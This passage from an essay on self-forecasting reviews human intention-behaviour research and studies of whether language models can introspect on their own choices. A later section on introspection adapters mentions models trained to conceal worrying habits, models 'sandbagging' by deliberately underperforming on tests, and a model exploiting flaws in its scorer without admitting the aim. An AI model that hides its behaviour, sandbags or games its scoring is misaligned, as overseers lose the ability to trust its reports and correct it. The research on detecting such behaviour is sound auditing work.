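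Marušić also holds that it is irrational to intend something while believing there is a significant chance that you won't do it. If Ruth intends to take the hill flat but puts her chance of signing for it at 60 per cent, then to be rational on this view she would have to become more confident or settle for a weaker intention, such as trying to resist the agent. White points out that an attempt can be worth making even when it is unlikely to succeed. A man who has committed a serious crime may have good reason to walk into a police station even if he expects to leave without confessing. Whatever rationality requires, people often fail to carry out their intentions.

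### How often people do what they intend

In a typical study, researchers ask people how strongly they agree with a statement such as "I intend to exercise at least five times a week", and later record what they did. In 2002, Paschal Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones), which covered 422 studies in total. The average correlation between intention and later behaviour was 0.53 (Sheeran and Webb, 2016, *The Intention–Behavior Gap*). Squaring this shows that intentions accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in behaviour. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) gives a range of 18 to 23 per cent from other reviews. The most recent large analysis, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025), pooled 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41, or about 17 per cent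 of the variation.

These correlations do not show how far intentions cause behaviour, since most people who intend to exercise may already do so. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments in which a treatment strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ) but changed behaviour by only 0.36. People seem to control their later behaviour less than the correlations suggest.

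For forecasting, though, the correlations are more relevant. A woman who runs every morning out of habit can correctly predict that she will run tomorrow, even if her intention has little to do with it. But the correlations may still be too high, because many studies rely on people's own accounts of what they did. In one review that Conner and Norman cite, intentions and people's sense of control together explained 31 per cent of the variation in self-reported behaviour, but only 20 per cent when researchers measured behaviour objectively.

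A correlation also does not distinguish between people who intend to act but do not and people who act without having intended to. When Sheeran separated the two groups, he found that most of the gap between intention and behaviour came from people who intended to act but did not, whom he calls inclined abstainers. Gollwitzer and Sheeran report in *Implementation Intentions* that people in health studies carried out their good intentions only 53 per cent of the time. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* finds a similar gap for physical activity, 48 per cent, and attributes it to people who intended to be active but were not. Jackson (2023) reports a gap of 47.6 per cent in *There remains a significant intention-behavior gap in physical activity*, from a later analysis in which very few people without the intention were active.

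"I won't" is usually a safer forecast than "I will". A person who has no plans to exercise can make her forecast come true by doing nothing, while someone who intends to exercise has to remember, find the time and make the effort. So people who say "I won't" may forecast more accurately without knowing themselves better.

People often forget to do what they intended. Among women who had intended to examine their breasts for lumps but had not done so, 70 per cent said they had forgotten. Nisbett and Wilson's doubts apply to this explanation, because it was given after the fact and is fairly comfortable. An experiment by Gilles Einstein and colleagues is better evidence. After a delay of only five seconds, 8 per cent of their young, healthy participants forgot to do something they had intended, and 24 per cent forgot when their attention was divided. In the previous experiments on stated rules,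 the card sorters almost never departed from what they had just announced, but they had the card in front of them and little else to remember.

People follow through more often if they also plan when and how to act, for example, "If I am about to leave the shower tomorrow morning, then I will examine my breasts". Gollwitzer and Sheeran report that across 94 studies, such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. This suggests that many inclined abstainers, people who intend to act but don't, described their intentions correctly. If they had never meant to act, a plan would probably have helped them much less.

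### Forecasts by other people

An observer does not have to share a person's intentions to predict what she will do. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, compared the two kinds of forecast because people tend to think they are more generous than their peers. They wanted to know whether people think too well of themselves or too badly of others. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, gives the results for three acts:

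| Act | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for peers | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for a cancer charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |

Students' forecasts were too high by 23 to 40 percentage points for themselves, but by only 3 to 13 points for their peers. In 1990, Robert Vallone and colleagues also found that students were overconfident in predicting their own behaviour over the coming academic year.

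The averages in the table do not show that peers know an individual better than she knows herself, because someone who gave every student a 61 per cent chance of voting would match the average without being able to tell voters from non-voters. The correlation between forecasts and actual voting measures how well forecasters can tell them apart. In one of the voting studies, this correlation was 0.51 for people's forecasts about themselves and 0.48 for forecasts by peers who knew five facts about them.

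That is practically a tie. The peers, however, were relying on what the voters knew about their own attitudes, because voters in the study in the table had themselves reported how interested they were in the election and how pleased they would be if their candidate won, among other things. So although the tie seems to count against privileged access, a voter may know better than anyone how interested she is in an election and still be no better than a stranger at working out from this whether she will vote.

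People who know someone well can do better still. According to Dunning, Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross found in 1999 that students' roommates and parents predicted how long the students' romances would last more accurately than the students did. These predictions were only partly about the students' own choices, because their partners could also end the relationship.

Dunning thinks that people give too much weight to their own intentions and overlook pressures that they can see affecting others. In one of his studies with Emily Balcetis, students put their own chance of helping a research assistant who had spilled a box of jigsaw pieces at about 90 per cent, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected the rate among other students to fall from 72 per cent alone to 50 per cent in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, the rate fell from 50 per cent alone to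 23 per cent in a group, a drop close to the one the students had predicted for others.

Dunning's studies complicate Nisbett and Wilson's view that people apply an observer's theories to themselves. The participants had a fairly good theory of how others behave but didn't use it to predict their own behavior, and their predictions would have been more accurate if they had.

People can also wrongly expect a circumstance to affect their choice. ScienceBlog (2001) describes a study by Epley and Dunning in which students had to divide an easy and a difficult task between themselves and someone else. Many predicted that they would take the difficult one, particularly if it would otherwise go to a 10-year-old girl. Most students who actually had to choose took the easy task, and they were just as likely to take it when the other person was the girl.

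People like to get credit for all these acts, so some students may have exaggerated to look good. Others may have taken "Will you buy a daffodil?" as an invitation to make a resolution, which researchers scored as a bad prediction when they failed to keep it. The bias also varies between groups. At a summer school in Mallorca, children from countries such as Britain later gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while children from countries such as Spain gave away about as many as predicted. Choosing one flat over the other would do little to improve anyone's opinion of Ruth, so these studies are a poor guide to how far off her forecast would be.

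### When the question changes the act

Predicting a choice can also change it. In 1980, Steven Sherman asked people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and 49 per cent predicted that they would. When they later received the request, 31 per cent agreed, compared with only 4 per cent of people who had not been asked for a prediction. The forecasts overestimated what the forecasters went on to do by 18 points, and what they would have done without being asked to predict by about 45 points. Sherman called such errors "self-erasing" because people's behaviour moves towards their predictions.

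Asking people about a behaviour can change it, which psychologists now call the question-behaviour effect. The effect seems to occur with large purchases too. In a study of more than 40,000 people, Vicki Morwitz and colleagues (1993) found that asking people whether they intended to buy a car raised their purchase rate over the next six months by more than 35 per cent.

Later analyses found much smaller effects than Sherman's. Wood, Conner and Miles (2016), in *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour*, pooled 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Wilding, Conner and colleagues, in *Can answering questions change health behaviours?*, found 0.14 across 96 studies of health. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found only 0.06 across 43 randomised trials.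 A standard formula translates an effect of size $d$ into rates of behaviour. If $p$ is the share of people who would act without being asked and $p'$ is the share who act after answering the question, then

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{\pi d}{\sqrt{3}}$$

If half of people would act anyway, an effect of 0.24 raises the rate to about 61 per cent and one of 0.06 to about 53 per cent. An effect of 0.24 would raise the 4 per cent in Sherman's experiment to only about 6 per cent, far below the 31 per cent he reported.

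Even the small averages may be too high, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish a trial that finds an effect. Miles and her colleagues found evidence of this publication bias. They also looked separately at the six trials whose researchers had published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only favourable results. These trials showed no effect on average (−0.02), while the other 37 averaged 0.09.

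Miles and her colleagues still conclude that the effect is probably genuine, though small and inconsistent. Trials that scored well on a general measure of quality found slightly larger effects than the rest, whereas one would expect the opposite if poor methods had produced the whole result. The six preregistered trials also test Sherman's idea only loosely. About two-thirds of their participants came from a single trial, in which researchers sent some people a questionnaire with a letter about bowel cancer screening. Anyone who threw the questionnaire away never answered a question about what they would do. Wood and her colleagues looked only at questions about intentions and predictions, so their estimate of 0.24 is more relevant to self-forecasts, but it comes entirely from published tests.

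This effect is too small to explain why intentions predict behaviour as well as they do, so researchers need not worry that most accurate forecasts come true only because someone asked for them. A particular forecast may still come true for that reason. For example, Ruth's sister will ask about the flat on Saturday, which probably puts more pressure on Ruth than ticking a box in a questionnaire would.

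### Three ways a forecast can fail

Suppose Ruth tells her sister on Monday that she will sign for the hill flat, and on Friday she signs for the canal flat. She may have misread herself on Monday, thinking she had settled on the hill flat when she was still leaning strongly towards the canal flat. She may have misjudged what would happen on Friday, if she did not expect the agent to ring and press her to take the canal flat, or thought she could resist him. Or she may have changed her mind on Wednesday, after trying the journey from the hill flat at rush hour.

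Introspection failed only if she misread herself. If she misjudged Friday, she knew what she intended on Monday but did not foresee how the agent's call would affect that intention. Forgetting also counts as misjudging Friday, since someone who knows she is forgetful can allow for it in her forecast. If she changed her mind, her report was true on Monday but no longer true by Friday. The agent's call can also lead her to change her mind, so a single failed forecast may have more than one of these causes.

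Some invented figures show how little a failed forecast may reveal about introspection. Say that Ruth reads her intention correctly 95 per cent of the time, that she keeps an intention until Friday 80 per cent of the time, and that she then manages to carry it out 90 per cent of the time. If these are independent, and we ignore forecasts that come true by luck, she is right in

$$0.95 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 \approx 68\%$$

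of cases. With perfect introspection she would be right in 72 per cent. Almost all her errors come from what happens after Monday.

Existing research gives only a rough idea of how much each error matters in practice. Conner and Norman report that, in seven studies of physical activity, intention and behaviour correlated at 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable but only 0.27 among people whose intentions did not. This fits the idea that people often change their minds, but researchers measured stability by asking people about their intentions more than once, so someone who misread the same intention differently each time would also seem to have changed her mind. The jigsaw study is clearer evidence of misjudging a situation, because students foresaw the group's effect on others but not on themselves.

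For important forecasts, Dunning recommends asking what other people would do in the same situation, or leaving the prediction to someone who knows you a little. Ruth could sensibly follow this advice about Friday by finding out how often tenants give in when an agent rings. The advice is less useful to a smoker who wants to rely on the tickle defence, because she has to know whether she has the urge now. She could recognise that urge accurately and still be bad at predicting whether she will smoke next week.

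## Whether language models can report their own choice tendencies

A language model is a program that writes one word at a time, computing from the text so far how likely each possible next word is and then picking one. It learned to do this from human writing, in which people often say what they would choose. So when it writes "I would choose the canal flat", it may be imitating how people talk rather than reporting its own state.

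In some ways, though, a model is an easier subject than Ruth. Its leaning can be measured exactly, because the program assigns a probability to each answer. Researchers can ask it the same question a hundred times in separate conversations without shifting that leaning, because it carries no memory from one to the next. Repetition did shift the leanings of people who worked through 50 versions of the bat-and-ball puzzle. Researchers can also make the model answer without writing any reasoning first, which is the closest it comes to choosing before deliberation.

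### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict what they would do in hypothetical situations. For example, if a model had to complete "Near the summits of Mount", what would the second letter of its answer be? A model that would write "Fuji" should say "u". They also asked whether the model would answer with an odd or an even number, and whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the original task in a separate conversation and compared its response with its prediction.

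The models did badly at first, about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder's team then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on sets of tasks left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

To make an observer comparison, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour.

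| Target model | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour less well than Llama did, even though GPT-4o is the more capable model. Its accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent, even with more examples of that behaviour. GPT-4o also had far more information than the people who watched a stranger make a hundred choices between homes.

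The models could also report how likely they were to give each answer. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. It should then predict a 70 per cent chance that the second letter of its answer will be "a". The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each question, without its probability. Even so, on a task like this, the average gap between Llama's predicted probabilities and its real ones fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points. When GPT-4o and Llama tried to predict each other, the gap fell only to 21.3. This result is relevant to Lewis's worry about agents who cannot tell how strong their desires are, although Llama improved less on other questions.

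In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but did not train it to predict its new behaviour. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old answers.

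Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may do all this by self-simulation. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In the Mount Fuji example, the earlier layers might arrive at "Fuji", as they would if asked for the completion directly, and later layers might then pick out its second letter. The model would be trying the task rather than inspecting a tendency it already had. This would explain why the trained models failed on long answers. When they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common name, and a model probably cannot compose a whole story in one pass through its layers.

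Self-simulation does not count as introspection if introspection must detect a state that already exists. It is closer to Moran's account of intentions, but a model is less likely than Ruth was to replace the leaning it is trying to report. Answering one question does not alter the network, so a trial run should give roughly the same odds as the real one. Self-simulation would also be a form of privileged access, since GPT-4o cannot run Llama. But it would reveal only how a model answers immediately, which may differ from what it would choose after several pages of reasoning.

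Models were no better than other models at predicting whether they themselves would give in to pressure. The researchers trained Llama to predict whether it would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", and it was right 74.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted Llama's switches with 76.5 per cent accuracy.

Song and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found no self-advantage when they asked models about language, an area where linguists have long relied on introspection by asking people whether a sentence sounds right. Song's team also explain why doing better than another model is weak evidence of introspection. Two models trained on different text differ in many ways, and those differences alone might make one of them better at predicting itself. By this argument, a near copy of Llama would be a better comparison for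 Llama than GPT-4o is. The objection weakens Binder's comparison between models, but it applies less to the experiment with changed behaviour, which compared a model's predictions with its own old and new answers.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar negative result from Song's group. Models predicted their own "temperature", the setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted the temperature of other models. They may have relied on self-inference, using general knowledge about how such systems behave. The survey concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

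### Hidden attribute weights

Morris and colleagues proposed the stricter test of changing how people choose in a way they could not predict. This is easier to do with a model, and Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the test on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in *Self-Interpretability*.

Researchers invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth looking for a flat, and gave each one random weights for five attributes. They trained language models on examples of each character's choices that never stated the weights. They then had the models choose on each character's behalf and fitted weights to these choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

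| Correlation of reported weights with the weights behind the trained model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the example choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning from the example choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models served as observers with common sense but no knowledge of the characters, and their reports were almost worthless. So the trained models were not simply guessing what people usually want in a flat. They also could not have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they could not see those choices when they reported.

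For the last row, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. This extra training also helped with new characters whose weights the models had never been taught, raising the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret because, with no taught weights to follow, a model probably chooses for a new character by common sense, and the same common sense could supply its report. The training may have taught it to put that common sense into numbers more accurately.

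Plunkett and colleagues point out that the trained models come close to the correlation of 0.80 found in people. The comparison is loose because people reported nine weights of their own, while the models reported five weights for an invented character. In later work, the researchers dropped the characters and told a model to make its own choices, and they found similar results.

The researchers do not claim that the models introspected. Training on the example choices may have changed how the model chooses and, separately, stored a description of the new preferences that the model repeats when asked. The reports would then be accurate without depending on the weights that guide its choices. Training would be a common cause, like the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, which causes both smoking and cancer although neither affects the other. The model's reports would become inaccurate if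 something changed its choices without changing the stored description.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for this difference inside the network. They repeated the training on Qwen3, a family of openly available models. Models of every size learned to choose by the hidden weights, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report them. Even that model learned to choose long before it learned to report. Partway through one training run, the correlation between its choices and the hidden weights was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. Later in the run, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

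Atkinson's team next estimated how much each part of the network contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared 32 models that reported accurately with 32 that did not, though all 64 chose well. They scored the overlap between the two tasks, with 1 meaning that both relied on the same parts in the same proportions. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. Reporting depended most on layer 38 in both groups. Choosing also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The researchers think that a model can report its preferences only if it stores them early enough for its existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use them. The greater overlap in the accurate models is evidence that accurate reports draw on some of the same information as the choices, which counts against pure recitation. But 0.34 is far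 below 1, so reporting may still depend largely on something else.

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested newer models on preferences that nobody had trained into them for the experiment. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B chose between pairs of drugs, policies or software packages. Each option had a low, medium or high level of four attributes, such as safety and efficacy. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most. Weights fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted 80.4 per cent of its new ones. In 61.0 per cent of cases, the model named the attribute that counted most according to those weights.

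The scoring method lowered this figure. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it named the attribute that most favoured the option their weights predicted. Models chose the other option about one time in five, and in those cases a truthful answer would normally have been marked wrong. A model with perfect self-knowledge would therefore have scored only about 80 per cent.

Another of their results casts doubt on whether the models consulted anything about the choice they had just made. In a fresh conversation, Freedman and Toni showed the same model the same pair and asked how decisive each attribute was, without asking it to choose. These ratings identified the right attribute 61.3 per cent of the time. The models therefore explained a choice they had just made no better than they could by judging the options in general, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. This isn't a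 full comparison with an outside observer, because a model may draw on its own preferences when it rates the attributes. All four models are small by the standards of 2026, and the Qwen3 results suggest that larger ones may report more accurately.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning does not reliably give the real reasons for a choice. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) cites several studies in which models' explanations systematically missed factors that had determined their decisions. Plunkett and colleagues observe that such studies usually check whether a model mentions an influence unprompted, so a model that omits one might still have been able to report it if asked. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, models named the right attribute 63.6 per cent of the time when they reasoned first and 58.5 per cent when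 they did not, averaged over all models and kinds of choice. Reasoning helped three of the models with every kind of choice, but the reasoning version of Ministral did worse than the ordinary version with every kind. Reasoning can also change which option a model picks, and an accurate report would then describe the model's deliberation rather than its earlier leaning.

### Guessing from the text

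Many tests of introspection in models lack the controls that Binder and Plunkett used. In one popular design, researchers compute a label from a model's internal activity while it reads a sentence. They show the model a series of sentences with their labels, then ask it to label new sentences. If it succeeds, it seems to be reading its own activity.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained a simple classifier to predict labels derived from a model's activity, using only the words of the sentences before the model had processed them. The classifier did as well as the model or better. The sentences described good and bad behaviour, so the labels could largely be inferred from their meaning. When the researchers used labels that still depended on the model's activity but were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always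 giving the more common label.

This resembles Nisbett and Bellows's result with the job applicant. But the criticism does not apply to Plunkett's experiment, because nobody could work out random weights from a description of two flats.

Singh and colleagues also set a stricter condition for introspection: a model must represent its state as its own, not merely be affected by it. They accept that Binder's models have privileged access, but a model that only simulates its answer would fail this condition. The distinction hardly matters for the tickle defence, since a smoker could learn the strength of her urge equally well from a higher-order representation or a trial run.

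Even models trained to report what is happening inside them can learn to guess instead. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report how active a single unit of the network was at a given word. The reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the unit's activity with a different value while the model was running, the reports for units in many parts of the network did not change to match. The models had apparently learned to estimate the value from other signals that usually accompany it, which the researchers call causal bypass.

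They propose testing reports on both natural and altered values:

| Accurate on natural values | Accurate on altered values | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model relies on something that usually goes with the value |
| No | Yes | The model detects that something is unusual |
| Yes | Yes | The model reads the value |

When the researchers included altered values in the training, the reports followed the alterations much more closely and became more accurate on text unlike the training text, such as Bengali. So a model can learn to read its own internal activity, but the skill did not carry over to units it had not been trained on. This makes it much less general than the inner sense that Locke and Armstrong described.

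Researchers could apply the same double test to attribute weights. They could find where a trained model stores the weight it gives to rent, increase that weight, check that the model's choices shift towards cheaper flats, and ask the model to report its weights again. A model that recites a stored description would still report the old weight.

### Noticing an inserted idea

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) altered the internal activity of Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they noticed. To isolate the idea of capital letters, he recorded a model's activity while it read text in capitals and subtracted its activity on a comparison text. In a new conversation, he told the model that he might inject a "thought", then added the difference to its activity. Claude Opus 4.1 reported an unexpected pattern that seemed related to loudness or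 shouting.

The two best models, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, detected and named an inserted idea about 20 per cent of the time, and only when Lindsey inserted it at a suitable layer and strength. They seem to have given few false alarms. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) notes that Lindsey's production models gave none in 100 trials without an insertion. In the successful trials, a model reported the insertion before it had written anything that could have revealed the idea, so it was not inferring its state from its own words.

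Another of Lindsey's experiments tested intentions more directly. He wrote an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, and in its next reply the model called the word an accident. But when he also inserted the idea of bread into the model's internal activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intended. It seems to have used its earlier activity to judge whether the word was its own, whereas most people who received a swapped photograph defended a choice they had not made. But the model was also easily fooled into accepting a word it had not chosen.

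Detecting an inserted idea is a different ability from knowing one's own leaning. A mechanism that responds to anything unusual in the network could detect an insertion, but it would not respond to a leaning of 70 to 30, which is part of the network's normal operation. The models Lindsey tested also had to identify a single idea, while an agent reporting a leaning has to say how strongly it favours one option over another.

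To test whether models respond to anything unusual, Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards an idea but nobody altered its activity. Four openly available models often classed these trials as insertions, even when told to distinguish insertions from the effects of the prompt. The researchers could not test the Claude models this way. Responding to something unusual would not by itself explain how Claude named the inserted idea, although inserting an idea may also make a model more likely to produce the matching word.

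Whether a model reports an inserted idea depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted ideas into a Qwen model while it processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped inserting them and asked the model about them. The model's probability of saying yes was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 39.9 per cent when they first gave the model a document explaining how it might have access to its earlier states, while the false-alarm rate stayed below 1 per cent. The same document made a Llama model less accurate. The researchers also found a strong signal of the insertion in the Qwen model's later layers, but the signal faded just before the output. A model's denial may therefore reveal little about what it could report, just as the answer "undecided" revealed little in Vicenza.

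A model's success on an introspection test can also be less impressive than it looks. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, had a model read nine sentences, altered its activity during one of them, and asked which. The fully trained model was right 89.6 per cent of the time, against 11.1 per cent by chance. But a simple classifier that read the model's activity scored 99.1 per cent, and it had already reached 98.3 per cent early in the model's training, when the model still did no better than chance. Locating an alteration this easy to detect requires little insight, and the researchers caution that success here need not mean that a model can report its reasoning.

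In other experiments, models failed to report information that was present in their own activity. Ferrara asked eight small and medium-sized open models whether he had altered their activity, and none did better than chance across more than 78,000 measurements. In the two models for which he had tuned the strength of the alteration, a classifier reading the same activity could tell whether it had been altered 75 per cent of the time for one and 95.8 per cent for the other. When he trained a model to report such alterations, it judged all 200 test trials correctly.

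*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a case that is more like a leaning, because the inserted state, a pattern of activity associated with pain, changed the model's behaviour. The pattern remained readable at the point where the model formed its answer, and the model could learn to name it without error. Without that training, only one of the researchers' ways of asking drew more reports of pain than matched control conditions did, and the excess was 2.2 percentage points. A leaning could likewise be strong enough to settle a model's choice and easy for a researcher to measure, but absent from the model's reports about itself until someone trains the model to report it.

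## Building an agent that reports its intentions

Engineers who want a model to report a leaning don't have to rely on whatever self-knowledge it already has. They can train it further, read its internal activity, or change how it decides. Suppose Ruth leaves the choice of flat to a program, which will sign a lease for her on Friday. On Monday she asks which flat it is going to take. Its designers could have chosen any of four ways to produce the answer:

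- ordinary self-description, in which the program writes "the hill flat" in the same way that it writes anything else;
- a separate reader, which is a second program that works out the choice from the first one's internal activity;
- a run-ahead, in which a copy of the program makes Friday's decision now and the program reports the result;
- a binding report, after which the program has to sign for the flat it named.

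### Training a model to describe itself

With ordinary self-description, researchers can question a fresh copy of the program at the moment of choice, which avoids the human problem of forgetting an earlier leaning. But the program can still give a plausible answer that has nothing to do with how it will choose, which is the failure Nisbett and Wilson described.

Training can reduce this failure, because researchers can give models known habits and correct what the models report about them. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several hundred copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a habit, such as always buying the cheapest home. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the introspection adapter, which they could add to any copy to make it describe its habit when asked.

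Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on 56 models from a benchmark called AuditBench. Each model had a worrying habit that its makers had trained it not to reveal. An automated investigator, which could make ten guesses about each model, found the habit 59 per cent of the time with the adapter and 53 per cent with the next best tool. Even a much smaller adapter, applied to a single layer of another model, worked about two-thirds as well as a full one. The researchers conclude that the adapter mostly brings out information the model already has, but they do not claim that this is introspection in the strict sense.

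The new failure is that a model with an adapter often reports habits it does not have, usually ones from the adapter's training. For example, the researchers tested two models that were "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on tests. With the adapter, 33.0 per cent of their answers described something like sandbagging, but so did 15.8 per cent of answers from comparable models that did not sandbag. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such answer raises the probability only to

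$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.330}{0.1 \times 0.330 + 0.9 \times 0.158} \approx 0.19$$

With the adapter, a model can also report its habits without reporting the aim behind them. One model had learned to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers. It admitted to 16 of its 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but never said that it was trying to get high scores.

These tests concerned general habits rather than a leaning in a single choice. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines the task even more narrowly, as describing how further training has changed a model. It is harder to get a model to describe habits it had before the adapter's training. For two such habits, Shenoy and colleagues got correct descriptions 8 and 10 per cent of the time, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when they added the same habits afterwards. Ruth's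 program might therefore report a recently acquired preference for cheap flats more readily than one it had always had.

### Reading the choice from internal activity

A separate reader does not ask the program anything, so the program cannot confabulate an answer, and being asked cannot change its choice, as it sometimes changes people's. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, built such a reader for two small models that decide whether to use a tool, such as a calculator. They trained a simple classifier on the models' activity just before the models began writing out their reasoning. Given one case where the model went on to use a tool and one where it did not, the classifier told which was which more than 90 per cent of the time.

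To test whether this activity affected the choice, the researchers took the average activity before tool use, $\mu_+$, and subtracted the average activity before other answers, $\mu_-$. They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activity $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards using a tool, and a negative one pushes it away. The strongest settings reversed between 11 and 79 per cent of choices made after written reasoning. A difference taken from an unrelated decision reversed none of them.

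In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it could not play songs. The altered model, after reasoning about the request, chose to set the volume to 100. Its written reasoning did not mention what had led it to that choice, so its internal activity would have been a better guide than that reasoning.

Much of the classifier's success may come from the requests themselves. A request to play a song clearly rules out a volume control, for example, so an observer who read only the request and the list of tools could often have predicted the choice. The alterations show that the activity has some influence, but not how much of the classifier's accuracy depends on it.

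As in humans, an early leaning that a separate reader detects in the model's activity may differ from the eventual decision. In the task studied in *Why2Speak* (2026), the decision formed late in the model's reasoning, so an early reading would miss it. A late reading may pick up information copied from the written explanation, so agreement between the two would not show that the model had the stated reason before it began reasoning.

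The reader can also report a passing thought as a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines activity just before a model mentions a possible answer in the middle of its reasoning. In two families of models, classifiers recovered the answer the model was about to mention far better than the one it finally gave. With another model and task, the final answer was easier to recover. If Ruth's program is about to write that the canal flat has a nicer kitchen, the reader might wrongly report that it has chosen the canal flat.

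### Running the decision ahead

A run-ahead includes the program's deliberation, so it avoids reporting a leaning that further thought would overturn. If the copy has all the information that the program will have on Friday, and nothing in the decision is random, it will make the same choice as the program. If the decision is partly random, a single run gives little information about how likely each choice is. If the copy chooses the canal flat in 70 runs out of 100, the true probability of that choice is probably between about 61 and 79 per cent.

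The agent still shares one human failure, misjudging the circumstances. On Monday, the copy has no information about the rent increase that the landlord will impose on Wednesday. Its designers may also forget to include a call from a pushy letting agent, much as people overlook pressures on themselves.

A run-ahead creates a new difficulty. The copy can't run ahead itself, or it would never finish, so it chooses without having seen a report, whereas the program will have seen one by Friday. Ruth also does not learn which way the program was leaning before it deliberated, because the report comes from a copy that has already deliberated.

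### Reports that bind

In some studies, people carry out only about half their good intentions, and a binding report is meant to close the gap between intention and action. If the program can sign only for the flat it named, its report will be right as long as that flat is available. But the wording of Ruth's question can influence the report just as it could have influenced the choice, and the program may still invent its reasons. Binding also creates a new problem, because the program can't respond to new information. If a survey finds damp in the hill flat on Wednesday, the program will sign for it anyway.

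In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent would leave its later choices open even if it could fix them in advance. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory would sometimes fix them. For example, such an agent may want others to believe that it will enforce a contract at its own expense, but once someone has broken the contract, it sees no benefit in doing so. Unless something binds the agent, its announcement that it will enforce the contract is false.

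Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced, an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. Such an agent could report what it would do and then do it without being forced. But Demski and colleagues also want a theory of trust to allow for later choices that the agent cannot predict, because realistic agents have to do some new thinking when they face a situation.

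Ruth's designers could have the program commit to a policy, such as "the hill flat unless the survey finds damp". The program could then respond to any news the designers had anticipated.

### When the report changes the choice

A report can influence a choice without binding it, for instance if the program reads its own earlier answer before it signs. Suppose it reports a probability $r$ of choosing the canal flat and then chooses it with probability

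$$f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r$$

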